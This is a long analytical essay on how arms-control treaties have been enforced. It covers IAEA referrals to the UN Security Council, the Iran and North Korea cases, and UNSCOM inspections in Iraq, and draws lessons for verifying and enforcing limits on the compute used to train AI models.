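# Arms-control enforcement precedents and what they offer AI treaties

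## Enforcement in arms control and the AI limits it might serve

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, test, keep or use. They have made such agreements on nuclear testing, missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons, among other things. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its treaty obligations. Enforcement is what other states or a treaty body do to stop, reverse or penalise a breach they suspect or have found.

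*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem of enforcing arms limits to November 1945, when Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States called for "effective enforceable safeguards" against destructive uses of atomic energy but made no specific proposal for verifying them. AI is now at a similar point. Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit the training of the most powerful models, and some political leaders want an international institution to help oversee such models. It is much less clear how anyone would enforce a limit, and most of the available evidence comes from arms control.

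### Four steps from suspicion to consequence

Enforcing a treaty means detecting a breach, getting access to the place where the proof would be, making a formal finding, and imposing a consequence. A different body usually has the power to decide at each step, and a case can stall at any of them.

States often start looking for violations from outside the suspect country, using satellites, radiation sensors and other intelligence tools that treaties call national technical means. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water relied on these alone. As Mayhew and colleagues recount, Washington and Moscow first discussed banning all tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for banning the tests they could detect from a distance, and underground testing continued. The other way to detect violations is routine inspection.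 The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has states declare the nuclear material they hold and checks the declarations with visits, samples, seals and cameras.

Access is harder because inspectors depend on the consent of the inspected state. A state may consent in advance by signing the treaty and still refuse entry on the day. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) lets one party request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another party's territory. The Security Council can also order a state to admit inspectors, as it ordered Iraq in 1991.

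A non-compliance finding is a formal decision by a treaty body that a state has broken its obligations. Inspectors report facts, and governments then vote on whether those facts amount to a breach, so politics enters the process at this stage, if not earlier. At the IAEA, the 35 states on the Board of Governors vote. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the CWC, the decision lies with the 41-state Executive Council and the conference of all the parties.

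Some treaties, such as the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, have no third party to rule on disputes. The INF Treaty had on-site inspections and a joint commission to discuss compliance, but each side accused the other of cheating, the commission could not resolve the accusations, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that states should take concerns about compliance to the commission early and, where possible, in confidence, since positions harden once a dispute is public. That is probably right, but confidential talks take time, and a state that is cheating can use that time.

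Treaty bodies have few penalties of their own. They can suspend a member's rights or cut off technical help. They can also refer a breach to the UN Security Council. Individual states can act without these bodies by imposing their own sanctions, leaving the treaty or using force. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Council's authority, but states have not always followed this rule.

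| Step | Nuclear safeguards (IAEA) | Chemical weapons (OPCW) | US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | IAEA inspectors; states can pass on intelligence | OPCW inspectors; any party can raise a concern | Each side's own satellites and, from the INF Treaty on, its own inspectors |
| Access | The secretariat asks; the Board can declare the matter urgent and require cooperation | Any party can request a challenge inspection; the Executive Council can block it only by a three-quarters vote | The treaty text fixes sites and procedures in advance |
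| Finding | Board of Governors | Executive Council and conference of the parties | Each side judges for itself; a joint commission discusses |
| Consequence | The Board can cut off assistance and refer the case to the Security Council | The conference can suspend rights and refer the case to the General Assembly and the Security Council | Each side decides for itself, up to withdrawal |

### Chapter VII and the veto

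The Security Council matters because it alone can bind every UN member. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it first determines that a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as trade embargoes and asset freezes, or authorise military action. The Council doesn't need a treaty breach to act, so it can act against a state that never signed the treaty in question. Nor does a breach oblige it to act, even if the case is referred to it.

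The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member can let a measure it dislikes pass without endorsing it. Procedural questions also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed. One permanent member therefore cannot keep a case off the agenda by itself, though it can block any sanctions.

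The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. A permanent member accused of breaching a treaty can therefore veto sanctions against itself.

American officials saw from the start that the veto could block enforcement. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to a new UN commission on atomic energy in June 1946, would have removed the veto from Security Council decisions on punishing atomic violations. The Soviet Union refused. The commission went on debating where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power and the commission stopped functioning. Every later enforcement scheme that runs through the Council has had to accept the veto or find a way around it.

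The Security Council veto is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for nuclear proliferation, where the suspects were mostly smaller states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that the capacity to weaponise AI lies with two countries and a limited number of companies, according to a UN News report on allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He presumably meant the United States and China, which both have a veto.

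### What a limit on AI training would look like

The usual proposal is a compute limit, which caps the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. These are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. AI chips perform vast numbers of these steps in parallel, and developers install them by the thousand in data centres.

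The total number of operations in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. For illustration, suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, though newer chips are faster, and that they reach 40% of that speed. In 100 days they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. To reach 10^26, the developer can run the same chips for about 290 days or run about 29,000 of them for 100 days. To tell whether a site has broken the cap, an inspector therefore needs to know not only how many chips it holds but also how long they ran, on what task, and whether other sites shared the work.

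A workable treaty would thus need more than a numerical limit. States would declare their large data centres, much as they declare nuclear facilities to the IAEA. They would also track chips from the factory onward, which looks feasible while only a few firms can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could then compare the chips sold with the chips declared, and the declared chips with the work done on them.

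The analogy with nuclear safeguards weakens when inspectors need to verify what a data centre is computing. Satellite images can show a large data centre's power supply and cooling plant, but not which calculations run inside. The same chips can train a forbidden model one month and serve ordinary customers the next. A cap on training compute also becomes less restrictive over time, because better training methods get more out of each operation. Even a cap that constrains developers when the treaty is signed will allow steadily more capable models unless the parties lower it.

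In March 1946 a board of American consultants warned in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report that inspection would be an inadequate safeguard if national governments otherwise exploited atomic energy without control. The warning applies to AI too. The nuclear industry barely existed in 1946, whereas AI is already a large commercial industry, and most of its developers are private companies. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) says the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. A treaty binds states, so if a company broke the cap, its government would have to stop it. If the government failed, the other parties would have to judge whether it had been unable or unwilling to act.

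### Where AI diplomacy stands in late 2026

No treaty in force caps the compute used to train an AI model. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union's AI Act, which is legislation rather than a treaty, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP that triggers extra duties for developers but does not cap compute.

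The most concrete recent text is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, a declaration that French President Emmanuel Macron brokered among governments and AI companies. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the version on Government.nl, contains promises by developers to have mechanisms to shut down their own models, including during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories will also explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with serious incidents. The text contains no compute cap, right of inspection or penalty. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

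Counts of the signatories vary. Stanciuc reported six countries and ten companies, the Dutch government's page lists nine of each, and Macron spoke two weeks later of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets. Losing that access would be a real consequence that requires no Security Council vote, but so far the idea is only a suggestion.

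Guterres has pressed for something broader. In September he warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Accounts differ on how much he asked for. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop the framework within a year, with credible and independent oversight, and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives the same deadline. The UN's own report says he called on states to "begin discussions". The elements it lists, including common approaches to testing, transparency requirements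 and independent oversight, concern verification, and none is a penalty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

An earlier appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), proposed something closer to arms control. Published on the Finnish president's website, it asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Twenty-two leaders signed it in September, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The published list includes no one from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

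Talks between the United States and China have dealt more with communication than with limits. In September the two countries agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for serious incidents, but nobody has said which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, without explaining how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), and any scheme to track chips would have to deal with them. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while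 Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

### How to judge an enforcement mechanism

There is no AI treaty to examine, so this section must rely on older arms-control cases, which can be compared only if the same questions are asked of each. The most obvious question is whether the enforcement mechanism stopped the breach. Inspectors can uncover a violation and a council can condemn it while the weapons programme continues. Even when a programme ended, the mechanism may not have been the cause, and deciding whether it was often means guessing what the state would have done anyway.

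How quickly enforcement must work depends on the breach. A state building a nuclear arsenal from nothing needs years, so an eighteen-month procedure may still finish in time. The illustrative training run above lasts 100 days and produces a model that its owner can store as files and copy, so by the time a breach is found, there might be little left to shut down.

Enforcement methods also differ in the harm they cause and who suffers it. Broad sanctions can hurt civilians who had no say in the breach. Air strikes can start a war, and withdrawing from a treaty in response to a breach frees the cheating state from its obligations along with everyone else. A mechanism can hardly be called successful if it ends one violation but destroys the whole agreement.

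The last question is how far the result depended on conditions that may not recur. Iraq accepted intrusive inspections after losing a war, when the Security Council's permanent members were unusually willing to vote together. An AI treaty would have to work in peacetime, quite possibly against a state that has nuclear weapons and a veto.

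## Referral from the IAEA to the UN Security Council

When a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the contract under which it accepts inspections, the strongest step the IAEA can take is to refer the case to the UN Security Council. Its Board of Governors has done this eight times since 1991, counting repeated reports on the same dispute as one.

### The procedure

Article XII of the IAEA Statute, which dates from the 1950s, sets out the general rules. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to immediately remedy any non-compliance it finds, and "shall report" the matter to all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state doesn't correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The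 agency's members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to suspend the state's membership rights.

No member of the Board has a veto, and a simple majority of those present and voting is enough for a non-compliance finding or a referral. The Statute requires a two-thirds vote only for the budget and any other questions the Board chooses to add. *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, instead puts the threshold at two-thirds of the 35 members. By that rule, the 2026 referral of Iran would have failed, because its 23 votes were just short of two-thirds.

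States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons each sign a safeguards agreement based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972). This template gives the Board a second ground for referral, which requires no proof that the state diverted material. The Board may report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons, but it must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. A state can take most disputes over the agreement to arbitration, but not this finding, so it can't use arbitration to delay a referral.

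The wording gives governments on the Board some discretion over reporting. Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but under the safeguards agreement it "may" report an inability to verify, and neither text sets a deadline. The Board can also avoid the duty to report by not calling a breach non-compliance. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to near weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council.

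Access is the weak point. Routine inspections cover agreed points in declared plants, usually with a day to a week's notice. If they don't provide enough information, the agency can seek a special inspection, which can cover other locations and information. The agency and the state must consult first, and the agency gets the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent", and the state must then act without delay. If the state still refuses, the Board has stronger grounds for a finding, but the inspectors still don't have access.

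Once the report reaches New York, the Council is free to ignore it, and its responses have ranged from nothing at all to sanctions.

| Referral | Grounds | What the Security Council did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Secret enrichment programme, found after the Gulf War | Condemned the breach and demanded full disclosure | Inspectors already in Iraq under a Council mandate dismantled the programme |
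| Romania, June 1992 | The new government disclosed that the old regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium | Nothing | Romania had already invited a special inspection |
| North Korea, April 1993 | Refusal of a special inspection | Called on it to comply, without sanctions | A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002 |
| North Korea, February 2003 | Expulsion of inspectors | Met once and agreed on nothing | First nuclear test in October 2006, then sanctions |
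| Libya, March 2004 | Secret weapons programme, which Libya had renounced in December 2003 | Welcomed Libya's decision | The United States and Britain removed the equipment, with IAEA verification |
| Iran, February 2006 | Nearly two decades of concealed nuclear work | Six resolutions by 2010, four of them with sanctions | Enrichment grew until the interim deal of 2013 |
| Syria, June 2011 | A building, bombed in 2007, that was very likely an undeclared reactor | Held a closed meeting and took no action | The investigation stayed open |
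| Iran, September 2026 | Unexplained uranium traces and refused access | Met in October, with no new measures | Inspectors still lacked access to key sites in late October |

Romania and Libya had already admitted their violations, and the Board reported them largely for the record. Iraq had lost a war and was already under sanctions. Only North Korea, Iran and Syria were real tests of referral, because their governments were still resisting.

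### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium from damaged fuel rods only once, in 1990, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant and had laboratories analyse the dust. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the plutonium was last purified. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and so had plutonium it had not declared. American satellite photographs showed two nearby sites that looked like hidden stores for reprocessing waste.

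Hans Blix, then Director General, asked for a special inspection of both sites in February 1993. North Korea said they were military sites with no nuclear role and refused. The Board looked at the satellite photographs, decided that access was essential and urgent, and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with China and Libya against and 4 abstentions, to find North Korea in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council.

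The IAEA had gone from request to referral in about seven weeks. The Security Council took almost as long to adopt Resolution 825, in which it called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards agreement. China and Pakistan abstained. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII or threaten sanctions. In June, after direct talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. This was a limited success, and Washington's willingness to talk probably contributed more to it than the resolution did.

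The special inspection never took place. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors select and measure samples, so inspectors lost the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier. The Board cut off most technical aid, and North Korea resigned from the IAEA. The United States began to seek sanctions at the UN and studied an air strike, while North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and returned with the outline of a freeze, so nobody found out whether China would have vetoed the sanctions.

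Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut its reactor and reprocessing plant and let the IAEA monitor them. In return, the United States promised to arrange two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running. North Korea did not have to answer the questions raised in 1993 until much of the first reactor was complete, and construction never got that far. The deal set aside the original breach to stop a larger one. It limited plutonium production for eight years, which is more than the referral had achieved.

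The Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras, sent the inspectors home and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA Board referred North Korea to the Security Council again in February, by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. The Council met in April but could not agree even on a statement.

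North Korea exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council voted unanimously for sanctions on arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury items. More than thirteen years had passed since the first referral, and the sanctions had to reverse a weapons programme instead of preventing one. The Council tightened them repeatedly, and by the end of 2017 it had banned North Korea's exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capped its oil imports. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests in those years. The sanctions may have slowed the programme and certainly made it more expensive, but they didn't end it.

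Monitoring of the sanctions proved easier to end than the sanctions themselves. In 2009 the Council set up a panel of experts to report on evasion, but the panel's mandate needed regular renewal. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal. The veto ended UN monitoring, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The sanctions are still binding, because lifting them would take a new resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto. A single permanent member can therefore keep an open-ended measure in force or end one that needs renewal. An inspectorate that depends on the Council would be safer with an open-ended mandate than with an annual one.

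### Iran from 2002 to 2010

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran's arrangements with the IAEA then required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so building Natanz in secret was not clearly a breach in itself. But the disclosure brought inspectors to Iran, and during 2003 they found uranium imports, conversion work and enrichment tests that Iran should have declared, some going back to the 1980s.

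The Board could have found Iran non-compliant in 2003, but Britain, France and Germany preferred to negotiate while keeping the threat of referral. That October, Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and to apply the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The threat had secured a real pause in enrichment, though Iran used the time to advance other parts of its programme. Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief negotiator, later told Iranian officials that one aim had been to keep the case away from the Security Council, and that Iran had continued installing equipment at its uranium conversion plant in Isfahan during the talks.

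Iran restarted uranium conversion in August 2005. In September the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance but did not yet report it to the Security Council. After Iran broke the seals at Natanz in January 2006, the Board voted to report the case, with support from Russia and China, which had both abstained in September. The Council's permanent members had agreed that it would wait until March before acting. Iran responded by ending its voluntary use of the Additional Protocol, so the referral's first effect was to reduce inspectors' access.

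The Council acted in stages, starting in July 2006, when it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran refused, and in December the Council banned the supply of sensitive nuclear and missile goods and froze the assets of people and firms in the programme. It banned Iranian arms exports in 2007 and added further restrictions on travel and trade in 2008. Resolution 1929 of June 2010 went furthest, banning sales of heavy weapons to Iran and Iranian work on missiles able to carry nuclear warheads. The IAEA's own penalty was minor by comparison. In 2007 its Board cut 22 of the agency's 55 technical aid projects involving Iran.

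The sanctions did not make Iran comply with the Security Council's demands. Iran ran a single cascade of 164 centrifuges in the spring of 2006, had installed about 8,500 by mid-2010 and had about 19,000 by late 2013. The sanctions did make some specialised materials harder to buy, which may have delayed its work on better centrifuges.

The heavier economic pressure came from the United States and the European Union. From 2010 the United States penalised foreign banks that dealt with Iran, and in 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, the currency collapsed and the economy shrank. Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after campaigning for relief from sanctions, and Iran signed an interim deal that November. The timing suggests that the economic damage influenced Iran's decision to sign.

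Some evidence suggests that sanctions don't deserve all the credit for the 2015 deal. American and Iranian officials had begun meeting secretly in Oman in 2012, before Rouhani's election, and the United States came to accept that Iran could keep some enrichment, which the Council had ordered it to suspend. Iran had also offered limits before any sanctions existed, proposing in March 2005 to start with about 3,000 centrifuges and expand later. The deal let it run about 5,000 for ten years, although with far stricter inspection and a cap on its uranium stockpile.

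Most plausibly, sanctions made a deal more urgent for Iran, and the American concession made one possible. The referral contributed indirectly by leading to Council resolutions that gave European governments legal and political cover for much harsher measures of their own. In Resolution 1929, for example, the Council noted a possible link between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear work, and the EU then targeted that revenue. Without the referral, the United States would have found it harder to recruit other governments.

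### The finding of 2025 and the referral of 2026

The second referral resulted from an investigation into uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites in Iran. Western officials suspect the traces are evidence of a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003, while Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The questions had been open for more than six years when the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, could not then rule out that Iran still had undeclared nuclear material, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a June 2026 joint statement by the four governments behind the later resolutions.

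| Board vote on Iran | For | Against | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005: non-compliance finding | 22 | 1 | Abstained |
| February 2006: referral | 27 | 3 | In favour |
| June 2025: non-compliance finding | 19 | 3 | Against |
| November 2025: demand for full compliance | 19 | 3 | Against |
| June 2026: demand for information and access | 21 | 3 | Against |
| September 2026: referral | 23 | 3 | Against |

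Accounts differ on the date of the finding. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) places it in June 2026, but the sponsors' statement and *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) both date the original resolution to June 2025. The Board restated the finding and pressed for access a year later.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the 2025 vote, and the United States joined the attacks. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June. It later let inspectors into some undamaged plants, including the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones. The IAEA therefore lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Grossi has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them.

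The Board delayed the referral for fifteen months. The sponsors introduced the September 2026 resolution with a second joint statement, which appears in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They said the Board had deferred its report in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026, and they described the report as a mandatory duty under the Statute. The Board could defer a mandatory report only because the Statute sets no deadline for it.

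The Board's demands became sharper in the meantime. In November 2025 it told Iran to comply "fully and without qualification" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Twelve members abstained. In June 2026 the Board called information and access "essential and urgent" (Newsday, 2026), the wording that obliges a state to act without delay under the standard agreement. It also said it would consider the timing and content of a report to the Council, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access*. Over the next reporting period, Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility.

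On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to have Grossi report Iran to the Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. One member could not vote because it had not paid its dues.

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued that any "non-compliance" stems from the American and Israeli attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). The attacks cannot explain the 2025 finding, which came before the first strike and concerned much older questions. His argument is a better defence of Iran's conduct afterwards. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", which may be true of collapsed or contaminated halls. But that does not explain why Iran also delayed visits to other declared facilities or withheld information on its enriched uranium.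 President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that Iran will accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran is also holding back access to use in negotiations.

The Council had few new measures left to consider when the referral arrived. Its earlier sanctions on Iran had already returned in September 2025 under the snapback procedure of the 2015 nuclear deal. Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that the committee meant to oversee them was paralysed. The Council had authorised a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions but never approved the members Guterres proposed.

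On 17 September 2026, eight days after the Board's vote, the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the resolution. Russia argued that the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme had ended when Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal, expired in October 2025 (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. The French ambassador said France would study how to keep the sanctions enforced. One option is to copy the monitoring team that a group of governments set up for North Korea after the 2024 veto.

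Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October. The Assembly cannot overturn a veto. The Council took up the referral on 27 October. Grossi asked Iran to provide information and access "without any further delay". Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls the referral largely symbolic, given the Russian and Chinese vetoes, and the meeting confirmed this.

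### Bargaining threat or record of failure

Iran's conduct between 2003 and 2005 is the best evidence that referral works as a threat. Iran wanted to keep its case out of the Security Council, and it stopped enriching uranium for most of that time. It had good reason to worry that Russia and China would allow sanctions, and they did so within a year of the eventual referral.

The threat of referral loses much of its value once the Board carries it out. Iran cut back inspections after the 2006 referral, and North Korea gave notice to leave the NPT before the Board had reported it. Milder pressure can provoke similar reactions. In June 2024 the Board censured Iran, which responded by expanding enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reacting to Censure, Iran Expands Enrichment Activities*. A European official told the association that Washington had been cautious about the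 vote because it thought Iran was "certain to escalate". The risk of such reactions is an argument for keeping referral in reserve, as the Board did in 2025 and 2026.

But that time, as the sponsors themselves conceded, holding back the referral did not improve Iran's cooperation. The case is a poor test of whether holding back works in general, because Iran had little left to fear from a referral. Bombs had already fallen on the sites in question, the old UN sanctions came back three months into the delay, and Russia and China would clearly block new ones.

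The other outcomes support the argument that referral mostly records failure. The Council has imposed new sanctions in response to a referral only once, on Iran in 2006. Iraq was already under sanctions for invading Kuwait, and the Council did not sanction North Korea until it had tested a nuclear device. The Board referred Syria nearly four years after an Israeli air strike destroyed the suspected reactor. The vote was only 17 to 6, with Russia and China opposed, and the Council took no action.

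Russian and Chinese votes on the IAEA Board are a fair guide to what the Security Council will do next. Sanctions followed the 2006 referral, which both countries supported, but not the 2011 and 2026 referrals, which both opposed. Their support may be necessary, but it is not enough. In 2003 China voted to refer North Korea and Russia abstained, and the Council still failed to act.

A formal record still has some use because it gives other governments an agreed set of facts and a justification for their own sanctions, as it did for the EU in 2010. The record helps most when the accused state depends on trade with those governments. It would help less against the United States or China, which could retaliate economically as well as veto Security Council action.

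AI treaty drafters could usefully copy the rule that lets the IAEA Board act when inspectors cannot verify compliance. The Board relied on it against North Korea in 1993, which is partly why that referral took only seven weeks. A training run leaves less physical evidence than plutonium, and a board that had to prove what a data centre had computed might never reach a finding. Under the IAEA's rule, refusing to show inspectors enough could be sufficient for a finding. Seven weeks is also shorter than a 100-day training run, while the fifteen months that the Board waited over Iran is long enough for more than four such runs in succession.

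## UNSCOM: disarming Iraq by inspection under sanctions

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council sent in inspectors with far greater powers than the IAEA had in other countries. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) spent more than seven years finding and destroying Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles, while an IAEA team dealt with the nuclear programme. Both teams largely succeeded. Yet in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons that no longer existed, because Iraq had never managed to prove that it had given them up.

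### The terms of the ceasefire

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687*, adopted under Chapter VII on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to accept the destruction of all its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. Iraq also had to give up nuclear weapons work and hand over any material usable in a bomb. The formal ceasefire would take effect only when Iraq accepted these terms, so refusal could have meant more war with the coalition that had just routed its army.

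Iraq had 15 days to declare its banned weapons and related sites. UNSCOM could then inspect the declared sites and any others it chose. The IAEA normally needs a state's agreement for each special inspection, but Iraq had to agree to all of UNSCOM's inspections in advance, under duress.

The resolution also kept the sanctions that the Council had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for war damage and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. The conditions for ending the ban on selling goods to Iraq were vaguer. The Council would review that ban every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices".

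Iraq thus had a strong reason to cooperate, but nobody had defined how much proof would count as completion. The Council also had to agree to end the oil embargo, so the United States or Britain could keep it in place with a veto, whatever the inspectors reported. The Council seems to have expected the work to be quick, since it allowed 45 days to draw up an inspection plan and another 45 for Iraq to hand over its weapons.

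### Surprise visits and seized documents

Iraq granted the inspectors detailed rights in an exchange of letters in May 1991, which UNSCOM's *United Nations Special Commission* quotes at length. They could travel anywhere without notice, enter any site above or below ground, copy or remove records, interview staff, and send samples abroad for analysis. They could also photograph sites from the air and inspect any number of them at once, which made it harder for Iraq to move equipment between them.

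UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, which also lent it laboratories and aircraft, including American U-2 reconnaissance planes. More than a thousand people from over 40 countries served on its teams. It spent only $25–30 million a year in cash, much of it from frozen Iraqi assets and later from Iraqi oil sales. The help from governments was worth about twice as much.

The inspectors' basic method was accounting. They worked out how many weapons and how much raw material Iraq had made or imported, subtracted what it had used in war or destroyed, and looked for the remainder. They began with Iraq's declarations and checked them against documents, interviews, suppliers' records and the remains of destroyed weapons. A gap in the figures could mean a hidden stockpile or bad bookkeeping.

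An IAEA team had an early success in June 1991. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes how the team's American leader, David Kay, followed tips from US intelligence and took a deliberately roundabout route to a truck park. His team found trucks loaded with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, and photographed them until Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq, which in April had denied having a nuclear weapons programme, then admitted that it had tried to enrich uranium by several methods.

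Iraq resisted the inspections more strongly in September. On the 6th it blocked the first team that planned to use UNSCOM's own helicopters, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. One missile inspection team could work only near Baghdad during the dispute and found a listening device in a hotel lamp, according to an inspector's diary from that month on GulfLINK (1997), a US Defense Department archive.

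Later that month Kay's team found a large cache of nuclear documents. Iraqi officials seized the documents and returned them with several items missing. On 24 September the inspectors paid a surprise visit to a records office near their hotel and refused to surrender what they found. The Iraqis would not let them leave with the papers, so the 44 inspectors stayed in the car park for four days. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership* reported that the inspectors slept on the documents to stop anyone taking them. Kay gave telephone interviews to CNN from the site.

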